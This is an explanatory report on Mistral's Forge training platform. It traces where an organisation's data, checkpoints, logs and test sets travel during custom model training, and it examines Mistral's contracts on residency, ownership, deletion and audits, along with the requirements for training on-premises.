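# Mistral Forge: where custom models are trained and who controls the data in regulated sectors

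## What Forge is and what data a training run handles

Forge is a platform for training, aligning and evaluating custom AI models on an organisation's own data. The French company Mistral announced it on 17 March 2026 at GTC, the chipmaker Nvidia's conference in San Jose, and sells it to companies and governments. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both formerly of Meta AI. According to 150sec, Mistral set itself apart early on by keeping its models open for others to use and adapt. It also made its current flagship, Mistral Large 4, open in October 2026.

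A Forge customer chooses where the training happens. Elisa Salamanca, Mistral's head of product, told VentureBeat before the launch that a job can run on Mistral's own clusters (where the company also trains its own models), on Mistral Compute (the infrastructure it sells as a cloud service), or on-premises (on machines in a data centre the customer controls).

For a bank with client files or a ministry with case records, that choice only partly determines where the data goes. A training run copies its inputs several times and produces a good deal of new material, and these copies and by-products may not all be stored in the same building.

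### How training uses documents

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that computes with them. During training, the software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve later predictions. Whatever the model retains of the text is spread across the weights, not stored as a file that someone could open.

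Most custom models start from a base model, which here means one that Mistral has already trained on general material. Continued pre-training repeats the prediction exercise on a large body of new text or images, such as manuals, legislation or source code. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, using example conversations, human preferences between two answers, or automatic rewards. A customer can instead train a model "from scratch", the most extensive option, which VentureBeat describes in its account of the launch. eWeek's *Mistral Forge Gives Enterprises a New Way to Build Custom AI Models* reports that Mistral also offers continued pre-training, fine-tuning and alignment work on existing models.

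Retrieval is the main alternative to training, and it doesn't change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, software searches a store of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. The documents stay ordinary files, so an administrator can restrict or delete any one of them, whereas removing a document from trained weights is harder.

The best-documented run on Mistral technology shows why an organisation might still put knowledge into a model's weights. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (Ray, Jawad, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that Mistral built with HTX, the science and technology agency for Singapore's public safety services. The team wanted the model to know Singapore's laws and institutions without web search because it was to run air-gapped, meaning cut off from outside networks. The air gap is a weaker reason to avoid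 retrieval than to avoid web search, since a document store can sit inside the same closed network. The team treats retrieval and knowledge in the weights as compatible, on the grounds that accurate knowledge in the weights reduces invented answers even where retrieval is in place.

### What Mistral sold before

Mistral's earlier customisation product was a fine-tuning service, which the company has since deprecated. Mistral's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* describes how it worked. The customer wrote training data as conversations between a user and an assistant, uploaded the files to Mistral's cloud, and picked a model. The customer could adjust two settings, the number of training steps and the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights). Only the assistant's side of each conversation counted towards training. The customer then used the finished model through Mistral's API, which lets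 other software send it requests. According to Mistral's *Fine-tuning*, a job cost at least $4 and storage cost $2 a month for each model.

With the old service, the examples went to Mistral and the custom model stayed there. The training data also had to be in question-and-answer form, so a company with forty years of engineering reports had to convert them first. Salamanca said this kind of fine-tuning "gets you to a proof-of-concept state" and no further.

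Forge takes in large volumes of unstructured data and covers every stage of training, using the recipes that Mistral's scientists use for the company's own models. At launch it worked only with Mistral's models, though Salamanca said support for other open models would follow. Customers can now feed in whole archives instead of selected examples, which matters as much for data protection as for performance.

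### One job from start to finish

Mistral's product page for Forge divides the work into data preparation, training, alignment, evaluation, lifecycle management and inference. The Phoenix run is a real example of nearly every step.

Preparing the training data begins with copying raw documents out of the systems that store them, which often removes the access rules that protected them there. Scanned pages also need to be converted into text. Mistral sells a text-recognition model for this that customers can host themselves. If a customer sends scans to a hosted service instead, the documents leave its infrastructure before any training starts.

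The Phoenix team then cleaned the data. It blocked unwanted web domains, ran classifiers over text and images to catch harmful content, and graded what was left as low, medium or high quality. Next it removed duplicates. It found exact repeats by matching identical stretches of text. To find near-repeats, it computed a compact signature for each document and compared signatures to estimate Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pieces two documents share divided by the number of distinct pieces in both together. If the estimate was above a set threshold, the team removed one of the pair. The cleaned corpus is a second copy of the organisation's knowledge, and in some ways a more convenient one to steal because it is already sorted.

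The team also mixed in some of the base model's original training data, known as replay data, so that the model would keep its general abilities while learning from the new material. The replay data presumably came from Mistral, so data in such a project moves both to and from the company.

Synthetic data is text that a model writes for another model to train on. For Phoenix, the developers retrieved legal and government documents from verified public databases, had leading language models write question-and-answer pairs based only on those documents, and discarded answers that strayed from the source. This exposes nothing when the documents are public, but a bank that did the same with loan files would expose them to the model that wrote the questions, wherever that model ran. Forge also has interfaces through which AI agents, including Mistral's coding agent Vibe, can generate synthetic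 data and launch training experiments, so it also matters where the agent's own model runs.

During training, the software regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the current weights. They protect against hardware failure and let engineers go back and pick the best version. Ray and colleagues tested checkpoints during training and merged several late ones to build the final checkpoint, so several nearly finished models existed at once. Phoenix has 123 billion weights, which take up about 246 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a checkpoint fits on a portable drive.

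Training also produces logs of settings, error messages and running measurements of how well the model predicts. These are mostly harmless, but they do not always stay where the training runs. The old fine-tuning service, for example, could send its metrics to Weights & Biases, an outside tracking tool.

Alignment involves human annotators. For Phoenix, they ranked competing answers for clarity, style and harmlessness, and a separate reward model scored pairs of answers so that training could continue without a person judging each one. Earlier in post-training, other annotators rewrote image captions using local knowledge and, where needed, web searches. For example, they corrected "Fire Engine" to "Electric Pump Ladder". The by-products are the rankings, the rewritten captions and the reward model, which has its own weights.

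To evaluate the model, the organisation needs questions with known answers that the model has not seen. The Phoenix developers wrote test sets on Singapore's law, government and public safety vocabulary, and searched the training corpus for overlapping runs of words so that the model could not pass by recalling memorised text. A private test set can reveal more than the documents behind it. Salamanca described a hedge fund for which Mistral helped develop custom benchmarks and then trained a model to do well on them. Anyone who obtained those benchmarks would learn what the fund is trying to predict.

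Lifecycle management, the next stage on Mistral's list, keeps versions of models, datasets, training runs and configurations, so that a customer can trace a change or return to an earlier model. This history is useful in audits, but it keeps old datasets and weights in storage, so a customer who has promised to delete someone's records has to look for them in every retained version.

The last step is serving, or inference, which means running the finished model so that people can use it. Where to run the model is a separate decision from where to train it. Mistral offers inference in a private cloud, on-premises or on Mistral Compute. It added regional endpoints in August 2026 (*In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*), and a month later announced a partnership with the data company Cloudera to run its models in customers' own environments.

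The choice of where to train a model exposes different data from the choice of where to serve it. An organisation that trains on Mistral's clusters and serves on-premises sends out its archive once but keeps employees' daily questions on its own systems. If it trains on-premises and serves from Mistral's cloud, it keeps the archive but sends out the model's weights and every question employees then type. Those questions may also become training data, because Mistral offers to retrain models on feedback from live use. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and American, British, Australian and New Zealand partners, recommends handling such feedback to the same security standard as training data.

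### Separate items, separate holders

By this point "where is the data?" has at least eight answers. In the arrangement least favourable to the customer, they look like this:

| Item | What someone could learn from it | Who else may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw documents | Everything in them | A hosted text-recognition service; the operator of the training computers |
| Cleaned corpus | Much the same, sorted and in one place | The operator of the training computers |
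| Synthetic examples | Facts from the documents, reworded | The company running the model that wrote them |
| Human rankings and annotations | What the organisation counts as a good answer | An annotation contractor |
| Checkpoints and final weights | The model's abilities, perhaps fragments of its training data | The operator of the training or serving computers |
| Logs and metrics | Size, timing and settings of the project | An outside tracking tool |
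| Test sets | Real cases with the right answers attached | Outside evaluators |
| Questions and answers in use | The organisation's current business | The operator of the serving computers |

In early 2024, a set of model weights nicknamed "Miqu" appeared online. VentureBeat reported Mensch's explanation that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. The leak did not involve a break-in at Mistral.

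TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that in May 2026 hackers offered for sale about five gigabytes of what they called Mistral's internal source code for training, fine-tuning and benchmarking. Mistral said that the attackers had not compromised its hosted services or user data. Mistral (2026) found that the attack involved a developer's device and had no impact on its wider infrastructure. But the same attack also put tampered versions of Mistral's software packages online for a few hours, and one of them collected passwords and keys from any Linux machine that loaded it. That could have included a machine in a customer's own data centre if it had internet access.

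Data can also leak through suppliers. Mercor, a startup that provides contractors for AI training work, suffered a breach in spring 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the group Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems, and claimed to have database records too. A breach at such a firm could expose an AI developer's annotation work even if the developer's own servers were secure.

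A court or an authority generally addresses an order to whoever holds or controls the data it wants, so legal demands can also be split among several parties. If a bank keeps its corpus on its own premises while one supplier has the synthetic examples and another has the logs, each supplier could receive a separate order.

### Residency, control and ownership

Sales material for products like Forge tends to present three separate promises as one. Suppose a Belgian insurer trains a claims model on Mistral's clusters, under a contract that keeps all data in the European Union and gives the insurer the finished weights.

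The location clause is a data residency commitment that fixes the region where the data is stored and processed. Data control is the power to decide who can read, copy, move or delete the data and the models made from it. The insurer shares that power with Mistral here, because Mistral's administrators run the machines. For example, the NSA guidance advises organisations to erase drives securely before reusing them. The insurer can do this itself and watch it happen on-premises, but on someone else's cluster it has to rely on the operator's assurance or an audit.

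Ownership concerns rights in the finished model, and the insurer could hold all of those rights while a copy of its claims files remained on a disk it cannot access. Mistral tells Forge customers that "the intelligence you create is uniquely yours", but the value of that promise depends partly on the base model. Mistral Small 4 carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company planned its own custom licence for Mistral Large 4. An insurer building on the larger model would need to read those terms before assuming that it could pass the result to a subsidiary or move it to another host.

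## Training on computers that Mistral runs

A customer without enough GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic of training) has to send its corpus to someone who has them. With Forge, it can train on Mistral's own clusters or on Mistral Compute. Mistral charges for computing time there, whereas customers who train on their own GPUs pay it only a licence fee and the price of any optional services, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Forge to help companies build proprietary AI models*. In August 2026 Mistral wrote that most of its customers serve finished models from their own data centres and cloud environments.

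### How the two options differ

Mistral has published far more about Mistral Compute than about its own clusters. Mistral AI's *Partnering with ambitious enterprises at the frontier* describes Mistral Compute as "reserved, dedicated capacity" and contrasts it with the hosted API, where customers send requests to machines they neither choose nor manage. A Forge job on Mistral's own clusters fits neither description. Mistral has not said publicly whether such a job has machines to itself, shares them with other jobs, or runs on machines that another job has just used.

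| Question | Mistral's own clusters | Mistral Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Are the machines shared? | No details from Mistral, which also trains its own models there | Reserved for the customer |
| Who administers them? | Mistral | Mistral, with more left to the customer on bare-metal servers |
| What separates customers? | A promise of strict isolation, with no method | Separate virtual networks |
| What protects stored data? | No details from Mistral | Encryption, optional customer keys, a wiping protocol |
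| Where are they? | No specific promise for Forge jobs | Europe |

The isolation promise in the first column comes from Mistral AI's French product page for Forge, *Concevez des modèles d'IA qui comprennent votre entreprise*. The measures in the second column come mostly from Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, and they vary in how much they protect a training corpus.

Mistral separates customers' networks with EVPN-VXLAN, a standard technique for running many private networks over the same cables and switches. The equipment labels each message with its virtual network and delivers it only within that network. A configuration mistake could still join two customers' networks, which couldn't happen with separate cables.

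Encryption at rest, which scrambles the data on the disks, protects against someone stealing a disk. A customer who holds the only key can also destroy that key to make leftover copies unreadable. Encryption at rest does much less to protect data from the people who run the machines. The software has to decrypt a document to train on it, so the text and the weights are in memory, where an administrator with enough access could copy them. Some Nvidia chips can also encrypt data in use, but Mistral doesn't list that feature for Mistral Compute.

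What the customer rents determines who those administrators are. When the service launched in June 2025, Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025) listed options from bare-metal servers to a fully managed platform. On a bare-metal server, the customer normally installs and runs the operating system, while the provider maintains the hardware and network. On a managed cluster, the provider also maintains the storage and the scheduler (the program that assigns jobs to machines), so its staff need administrator accounts. Mistral doesn't publish who can log in at each level. A bank that picks the managed version for convenience gives up some of the control that made reserved machines attractive.

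Mistral Compute also took on its first outside customers only in March 2026, the month Mistral launched Forge, so its methods for keeping customers apart have had less than a year of use. The two options may not be physically separate, because Mistral runs its own products, such as the coding agent Vibe, on the same computers.

### Buildings, chips and capacity

Mistral's French sites are at Bruyères-le-Châtel, which has 44 megawatts of power, and Les Ulis, both in the Essonne department south of Paris. It is adding a site in Sweden with the data-centre company EcoDataCenter. Mistral's timeline lists that project as "in motion" in February 2026 and gives no opening date.

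Published chip counts for the French base differ. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* put 18,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, in an Essonne data centre. The later figure for Bruyères-le-Châtel is 13,800 GB300s, a newer version. The site is too small for both sets of chips. Nvidia fits 72 in a rack that draws roughly 120 kilowatts or more, so all 31,800 would fill about 440 racks and need at least 53 megawatts.

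The most likely explanation is that Mistral planned for 18,000 chips at launch and later ordered fewer of the newer chip. This is consistent with its timeline, in which GB200 racks arrived in July 2025 and GB300s in December. The timeline also means some GB200s are in service alongside the newer chips, but Mistral gives no current total.

Mistral names EcoDataCenter as the building operator in Sweden, but its cloud page doesn't name one for the French sites. An operator that supplies only power, cooling and security guards usually has no account on the computers, but it controls who can enter the building. Disk encryption helps protect the data from people with physical access. A customer that needs to know who has that access should ask for the operator's name at each site.

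*Mistral AI wants to build 1 gigawatt of European compute by 2030*, from VentureBeat, reports that Mistral aims for 200 megawatts by the end of 2027, between four and five times the capacity of Bruyères-le-Châtel, and a gigawatt by 2030. To pay for this, Mistral is asking large customers to commit years ahead. In return, they get access to infrastructure that Mistral builds, through the European Compute Units it announced in August 2026. They can spend these units on any Mistral Compute product as their needs change. The heads of the chip-equipment maker ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM, the travel-technology company Amadeus and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts endorsed the plan.

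Mistral's announcement doesn't define how much computing one unit provides. It also leaves the location of new capacity open, because Mistral will decide what to build and where based partly on the pooled demand. A company that commits now for 2029 can't know which building will hold its data, so a contract that fixes the country is about the best it can get.

### What Mistral may do with personal data

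The main public contract covering personal data is Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), which is part of the company's service agreements. Its text of 12 March 2026 still largely applies. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that monitors companies' terms, compared it with the 27 July version and found changes in four sentences, most of them trivial. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Data Processing Addendum* lists no later change.

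Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles it on the controller's instructions. The addendum makes the customer the controller and Mistral the processor. A bank that trains on client files therefore remains responsible to those clients for what happens to their data on Mistral's machines. Mistral must follow the bank's documented instructions unless a law requires otherwise, and must then tell the bank if the law allows it.

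Mistral is also a controller for some purposes, including training its own models. The March version made exceptions for customers who had opted out, and for customers who had not opted in when using products with training off by default. The July version shortens this to "unless Customer is or has opted-out of training". The effect is probably the same, but whether the exception covers a Forge customer now depends on a default setting, and the addendum neither gives that setting nor mentions Forge.

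The wider Commercial Terms have changed in the same direction. ConductAtlas' *Training Data License and Opt-Out Carve-Outs* quotes the May 2026 version, which barred Mistral from training on customer data with five exceptions, including experimental "Labs Models" and anything agreed in an order form. Where an exception applied, Mistral received a perpetual and irrevocable licence. According to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Commercial Terms* (2026), the August revision replaced several of the exceptions with a default for each product, and an opt-out for other products doesn't carry over to Labs or Preview Models. A Forge customer that starts from an experimental base model should check which rule covers its training data.

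The August revision also widened the definition of customer data to include "access to data" and "coding environment". Customers keep ownership of their customer data, so the wider definition extends what they own as well as what Mistral may collect. The summary covers only the added collection, which it describes as bad for customers.

Feedback is easier to overlook as a source of training data. If an employee clicks "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" in a Mistral app, the addendum lets Mistral train on the click, the question and the answer. A team that tests its custom model this way could give Mistral the difficult cases it cares about.

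The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin. The addendum's description of the data Mistral handles lists "None" for special categories. A hospital, or a ministry with disability files, would therefore need a description written for its own project before uploading anything.

A police agency training a model to recognise extremist propaganda on Mistral's infrastructure would need a written exemption from Mistral's terms, because its corpus would deliberately include material that customers must report. The November 2025 version of Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) requires customers on that infrastructure to report content that incites terrorism or depicts child abuse, among other things, and gives Mistral a permanent right to use reported material to improve its products. It also allows automated monitoring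 of use. These terms predate Forge and seem to have been written for chatbots.

### Breaches, deletion and inspection

Mistral promises to notify the customer "without undue delay" after becoming aware of unauthorised access to personal data. It does not commit to a specific number of hours and may supply the details in stages. The customer, however, as controller, generally has 72 hours under the GDPR to tell the regulator after learning of a breach.

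Mistral's September 2026 terms, quoted in ConductAtlas's *Mistral AI Commercial Terms*, cap each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. An insurer that had paid €2 million in that period could recover at most €2 million for a leak, even if it exposed every claim the insurer had ever handled. Breaches of confidentiality used to be exempt from the cap, but Mistral removed that exemption in August, according to ConductAtlas's summary. Mistral's May 2026 terms for models delivered through partners still include the exemption, so a customer that runs the models through a cloud provider may have the better contract on this point.

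When the service ends, the deletion clause requires Mistral to delete or return the personal data it has processed for the customer. That data becomes inaccessible 30 days after the customer loses access. During the contract, the stated retention period is the duration of the agreement. The addendum doesn't require Mistral to erase the corpus when a training run finishes, even if the run takes only a few weeks of a three-year contract. The customer can instruct Mistral to do so, and should probably give that instruction in advance.

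Customers in the EU can also ask Mistral to erase their exportable data and assets under the EU Data Act, a law that among other things helps customers switch cloud providers. ConductAtlas' *EU Data Act Switching and Deletion Rights* describes Mistral's terms, which require two months' notice and cover products on Mistral's own infrastructure under agreements made since 12 September 2025. Customers may want to settle beforehand whether checkpoints and reward models count as assets.

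Checking whether Mistral has kept these promises is slow. A customer can first ask for documents. If these can't reasonably satisfy the customer, it may send an independent auditor once a year, with 90 days' notice and at its own expense. Mistral has a say in choosing the auditor, and the findings are Mistral's confidential information. The audit could confirm that a wiping procedure exists, but the auditor would arrive too late to see a particular disk being wiped. Banks also have to compare these limits with their own rules on suppliers.

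Most customers will rely on certificates instead. An earlier version of the Mistral Compute page, which couAUIA shared on Hacker News in *Mistral Compute?*, listed four ISO standards and "ANSSI II-901". Only ISO 27001 covers information security. The other three ISO standards cover quality, environmental and energy management. II-901 is a French government instruction on protecting sensitive information systems. It is separate from SecNumCloud, the French cybersecurity agency's qualification for cloud services.

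The newer version of the page lists none of these. The omission could be due to a redesign and doesn't show that any certificate has lapsed. Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, an entry in a software directory, credits the company with ISO 27001, the privacy standard ISO 27701 and SOC 2 Type II, an auditor's report on how security controls worked over a period. A certificate covers only the sites and services in its scope statement, so an audit of Mistral's chatbot service, for example, would reveal little about a training cluster in Essonne. A Forge customer therefore needs to see the scope statement.

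### Where the data may travel

The addendum allows personal data to leave the EU. Customers authorise Mistral in advance to send it to any country whose protections the European Commission considers adequate, and to other countries under the Commission's standard contractual clauses or other safeguards.

Many of these transfers would go to sub-processors, the suppliers that handle personal data on Mistral's behalf. The customer gives general permission to use them, and Mistral stays liable for their failures. Mistral publishes the current list in its online Trust Center. When it proposes a new sub-processor, the customer has ten days to object and can do so only on reasonable data protection grounds. If they can't agree, Mistral may end the contract or the affected service, so a customer that objects during a training project could lose the service before the project is finished.

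Schneider (2025) reported in *Mistral starts processing personal data in USA* that in February 2025 Mistral added the United States to its processing locations on Google Cloud, which had been limited to Ireland. Mistral had also been required to tell customers about any change to its list of sub-processors, but the new terms required this only when it added or replaced one. Schneider pointed out that the new wording would not cover the change Mistral had just made, because Google was already on the list.

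The current addendum keeps the narrower wording for email notices. Another clause promises reasonable notice of "any changes" to the list, but it refers to changes made before Mistral engages a new supplier. Mistral AI's *Who are your subprocessors, and how can I stay updated on changes?* likewise lets customers subscribe to emails sent when the company adds or removes a subprocessor. An existing supplier could apparently still start work in another country without Mistral emailing customers.

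Mistral no longer makes a general promise to keep data only in the EU. Mistral AI's *Where do you store my data or my Organization's data?* says that it hosts data in the EU by default, but that some features temporarily transfer data to the locations listed for its sub-processors. A practical precaution is to save a dated copy of the sub-processor list when signing, including the Google Cloud entry and its locations. Some sub-processors may also be subject to American legal demands wherever their servers are.

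The regional endpoints that Mistral introduced in August 2026 give firmer control, but only over inference. A customer chooses Europe or the United States, and Mistral runs the model and the associated processing there, apart from "limited, safeguarded transfers" to sub-processors elsewhere. According to Mistral AI's *Regional inference*, using these endpoints adds 10% to the standard price of input and output. An insurer could use them to keep its employees' daily questions in the EU, apart from those transfers.

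Neither the announcement nor the documentation extends the arrangement to training. Mistral Compute comes closest, offering Nvidia GPUs in Europe for "demanding training and inference". That offer covers the location of the chips but not the rest of a Forge job, such as the model that writes synthetic examples, the text-recognition service or an engineer in another country who reads error logs. A customer that wants the whole job to stay in the EU needs a contract that covers each step of the training pipeline.

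### Who owns the custom weights

Mistral clearly states in its marketing that the customer owns the result, but its public contracts are less clear. According to ConductAtlas' *Output Ownership and Assignment*, the Commercial Terms of May 2026 let customers keep their data and own "all Output", as far as the law permits. Output would normally mean what a model produces when someone uses it, and the clause doesn't mention model weights.

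Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026) are the best public indication of how the company treats customised models by default. They apply to models that customers get through cloud providers and resellers, so they don't govern a Forge job on Mistral's machines. Their definition of output excludes model weights. Under the terms, Mistral keeps ownership of its products, including modifications, while the customer owns the "developments" it makes to customise them.

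That division works reasonably well for some kinds of training. Forge supports low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones that the customer can store separately and identify as its own development. Continued pre-training, however, usually adjusts the base weights themselves. Each weight then reflects both Mistral's earlier training and the customer's documents, and nobody can separate the two.

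When a partner contract ends, the customer must stop using its customised models, destroy every copy it holds and certify this within seven days. The customer may therefore have no model to run, even if it legally owns its development. If Mistral applied the same default to a Forge contract, a ministry that had spent two years training a model could lose it by changing supplier.

An open base model improves the customer's position. Mistral Small 4's Apache licence, for example, lets a customer use the base model independently of its contract with Mistral. But after training on Mistral's computers, the finished weights are on Mistral's disks, so the customer needs the right to collect them as well as the right to use them. Useful contract clauses specify which checkpoints Mistral hands over, in what format, whether the reward model is included, and whether the customer may still run the weights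 after the contract ends.

Large customers can probably get such clauses. Mistral AI's job advertisement *Compute legal counsel* describes a lawyer who will draft and negotiate Mistral Compute deals and build internal templates for them. Smaller customers on standard terms have less protection than they did. Until September 2026, they could object to a material change in the Commercial Terms and continue under the old version for up to a year. According to ConductAtlas's summary of the September revision, for most changes they must now accept the new terms or stop using the service before the changes take effect.

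## Training in the customer's own data centre

When a customer trains on-premises, the training software saves the finished weights on the customer's own disks, so the customer doesn't have to ask Mistral for them. The customer still needs a licence to keep using the weights, and it does most of the work that Mistral would do if the training ran at Mistral's own sites.

Mistral AI's *AI Studio*, a page about the company's platform for building with its models, uses "self-hosted" for deployments on the customer's own premises and for those in a private network inside a cloud provider's data centre. In the second case, the cloud provider still runs the hardware.

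Mistral AI's developer documentation appears to have no installation guide for Forge. The likely procedure can be inferred from Mistral's public statements, what large training jobs generally require, and other companies' instructions for similar software.

### What the customer has to provide

The minimum number of GPUs depends mainly on memory. A common training method uses about 16 bytes for each weight: two for the weight itself, two for the latest correction to it, and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages. For a model the size of Phoenix, that comes to:

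123 billion weights × 16 bytes ≈ 2 terabytes

The intermediate results for each batch of text take up additional memory. An Nvidia H100, a widely used GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so training needs at least 25 of them and more realistically 32, in four servers of eight. Running the finished model takes only four GPUs. A bank that already runs a model of this size on-premises may therefore have only an eighth of the GPUs it needs to train one.

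LoRA needs far less memory because it leaves the base weights unchanged and doesn't have to store corrections or averages for them. The job can therefore fit on one eight-GPU server. Mistral AI's *Your domain expertise. Your custom models. In your control* also lists QLoRA, which saves more memory by compressing the base weights.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Running at 40% of their top speed, 32 H100s would need about a week to train Phoenix on 10 billion tokens and more than two months for 100 billion. Mistral Small 4 would be much quicker to train. According to VentureBeat, it has 119 billion weights but uses only 6 billion for each token, so it needs nearly as much memory as Phoenix but about a twentieth of the arithmetic.

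The GPUs also exchange results at every training step. In a common arrangement, each one receives the equivalent of the whole model, 246 gigabytes in this example, at least once per step. That takes about five seconds at 400 gigabits per second but more than three minutes at 10, which would leave the expensive GPUs idle most of the time.

NVIDIA's *System Requirements* for Run:ai, its software for sharing GPUs among jobs, calls for storage that every machine can access in the same way, to hold training data, code, checkpoints and weights. Run:ai also requires Linux and Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. Forge's requirements may differ, but any large job needs a lot of disk space. For this model, a checkpoint from which training can resume takes about 1.5 terabytes, six times as much as the finished weights, because it includes the running averages.

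The customer also needs people to run the cluster and prepare the data. Patience (2026) argues in *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?* that most companies' data isn't in good enough order. In a survey by his research firm, Futurum, 42% of respondents spent more than half their time maintaining and organising data. Mistral's data-cleaning tools help with preparation, but they can't determine who may use which records.

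### Bringing in the software

An ordinary on-premises site has some internet connection, usually behind a firewall. At an air-gapped site, staff have to carry files in or pass them through a guarded link.

At a site with an internet connection, administrators can download the software and base weights. Anyone can download an open model such as Mistral Small 4, but closed models require an agreement with Mistral. *Reference Architecture*, a guide from the French provider OVHcloud to running the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large on its cloud, includes a step in which the customer retrieves licence information from Mistral's console.

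For an air-gapped site, GitLab's instructions for its own self-hosted AI tools give a good idea of the extra steps:

1. On a connected machine, download the model weights and the containers (packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run).
2. Move them across on physical media or through a controlled gateway.
3. Load the containers into an internal registry, from which the offline machines install software, and copy the weights to local storage.
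4. Start the software under an offline licence and test it.

Cartesia's *Air-Gapped*, a guide to running its AI software offline, describes such a licence. The site uses a file instead of checking with Cartesia's servers in real time, as connected sites do.

Mistral would need a similar arrangement for Forge. Mistral AI's *Mistral x Cloudera* says customers can run finished models in air-gapped environments, but Salamanca didn't mention air gaps when describing on-premises training. Before signing, a ministry that needs an air gap should ask Mistral to demonstrate a complete training run without an outside connection.

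Other suppliers' software may also try to connect to outside servers. Mistral AI's *Self-Deployment* recommends vLLM, a program for serving models. According to TrueFoundry's *Air-Gapped AI*, if tokenizer files, which define how to split text into tokens, are missing, vLLM by default looks for them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some similar programs send usage reports to outside servers at startup. Administrators have to supply the missing files locally and turn off the reports.

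### Running and repairing a job

To start a job, an engineer specifies the cleaned corpus, the base weights and the training settings. A scheduler assigns the GPUs, and the software writes checkpoints and logs to the shared storage, so if a GPU fails, the job loses only the work since the last checkpoint.

Eight days after Forge's launch, Mistral AI (2026) put new terms into effect for products that run on customers' machines. Under them, the customer is "solely responsible" for configuring its infrastructure and fixing problems with it, and Mistral isn't responsible for data loss. If a storage failure destroyed every checkpoint six weeks into a run, the customer would bear the loss. The terms don't mention Forge, so a Forge contract could set different rules.

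Faults in Forge itself are harder to fix, because Mistral's engineers know the code but the customer has the data and the logs. A program that fails on a badly formatted document may print part of the document in the error message, and a crash file can contain whatever was in memory. The customer can send a log or share a screen from a connected site, but at an air-gapped site someone has to remove sensitive text from the log and carry it out, or a Mistral engineer has to come in. A fault that takes an hour to fix over a video call could take days at an air-gapped site.

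Updates can also introduce malicious code. The tampered Python package from the May 2026 attack on Mistral was online for about three hours, so customers that waited a few days before installing new versions would have avoided it. The package downloaded its main malicious program from an outside server, a step that would have failed on an air-gapped machine. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the package also contained destructive code aimed at systems in Israel and Iran. Mistral advised customers to check their private mirrors, caches and container images, which can retain a bad copy after the public one is removed.

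But delaying updates leaves known weaknesses in place for longer. Mistral's documentation lists a security advisory about shell permissions (which control the commands a program may run) in Vibe, the coding agent that can launch Forge experiments. A customer that delays routine updates still needs a fast way to install urgent fixes.

### Does Mistral see the data?

Salamanca told VentureBeat that when customers train on their own clusters, "we don't see anything of it". This is plausible as a description of where the files are, because the customer doesn't have to upload its corpus to Mistral and Mistral's administrators don't run the machines. However, she gave no technical evidence, and the claim is much weaker if the customer buys help from Mistral.

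Mistral sells that help as part of Forge. Its forward-deployed scientists work inside the customer's team, much as the data-analysis company Palantir places its engineers with clients. According to *Mistral Debuts Forge to Bridge Enterprise AI Data Gap*, they clean data and build evaluation frameworks. They can hardly do either without reading some of the documents, and the hedge fund's benchmarks are an example of this.

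Other Mistral staff may need even broader access. Mistral AI's *Services* lists deployment engineers who look after uptime and security, which often requires an administrator account. Mistral AI's "Embedded AI Lab" listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace includes performance monitoring, so access could continue after launch. If embedded staff handle client files, Mistral could become a processor under the GDPR even though no file leaves the building.

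The same listing includes a promise to teach the customer's staff enough to take over. Mistral's 2026 agreement with HTX also includes help building the agency's technical skills, according to Tech Edition's *Mistral AI expands Singapore partnerships for secure AI deployment*. A customer can use such a promise to set a date for closing Mistral's accounts.

The terms for customers' machines also let Mistral audit the customer once a year, using an auditor of its choice. Mistral must give ten business days' notice, while a customer must give Mistral 90 days. The customer must give access to its premises and computer systems, and the right to audit lasts until a year after the contract ends. The audit is meant to check compliance with the contract, but the clause doesn't exclude training data.

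Mistral AI also creates aggregated or anonymised "Usage Data" from performance measurements, product use and feedback, which it owns and can use to improve its products. The November 2025 version of its terms for customers' machines had no clause on Usage Data. Neither version explains how Mistral would collect the data from a customer's site.

On-premises customers avoid two of the rules that apply on Mistral's infrastructure: automated monitoring and the duty to report prohibited content. A police agency with a corpus of extremist propaganda would probably not need an exemption in its own data centre.

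| Channel | What could get out | Documented or only possible? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded staff | Documents, test questions, answers | Documented as a service | Customer's own laptops and accounts; samples without names; a closing date for access |
| Remote support | Anything on the shared screen | Possible | Temporary, recorded sessions that the customer can end |
| Error logs | File names and fragments of text | Possible | Local redaction; reproducing the fault with invented data |
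| Licence checks | Identity of the machine, time of use | Possible for Forge | Offline licence file |
| Software updates | Passwords and keys, if someone has tampered with the update | Documented for another Mistral package | Signature checks, a waiting period, an internal registry |
| Synthetic data | The source documents | Possible, if an outside model writes it | A local model |
| Audits | Whatever the auditor can open | Documented in standard terms | A contract limit to licence records; an escort |
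| Usage reports | Counts of seats, pages or machines | Documented for plans with usage limits | Review before sending |
| Automatic usage data | Measurements and feedback | Documented for Mistral's command-line tool, possible for Forge | Opt-out; a block on outgoing connections |
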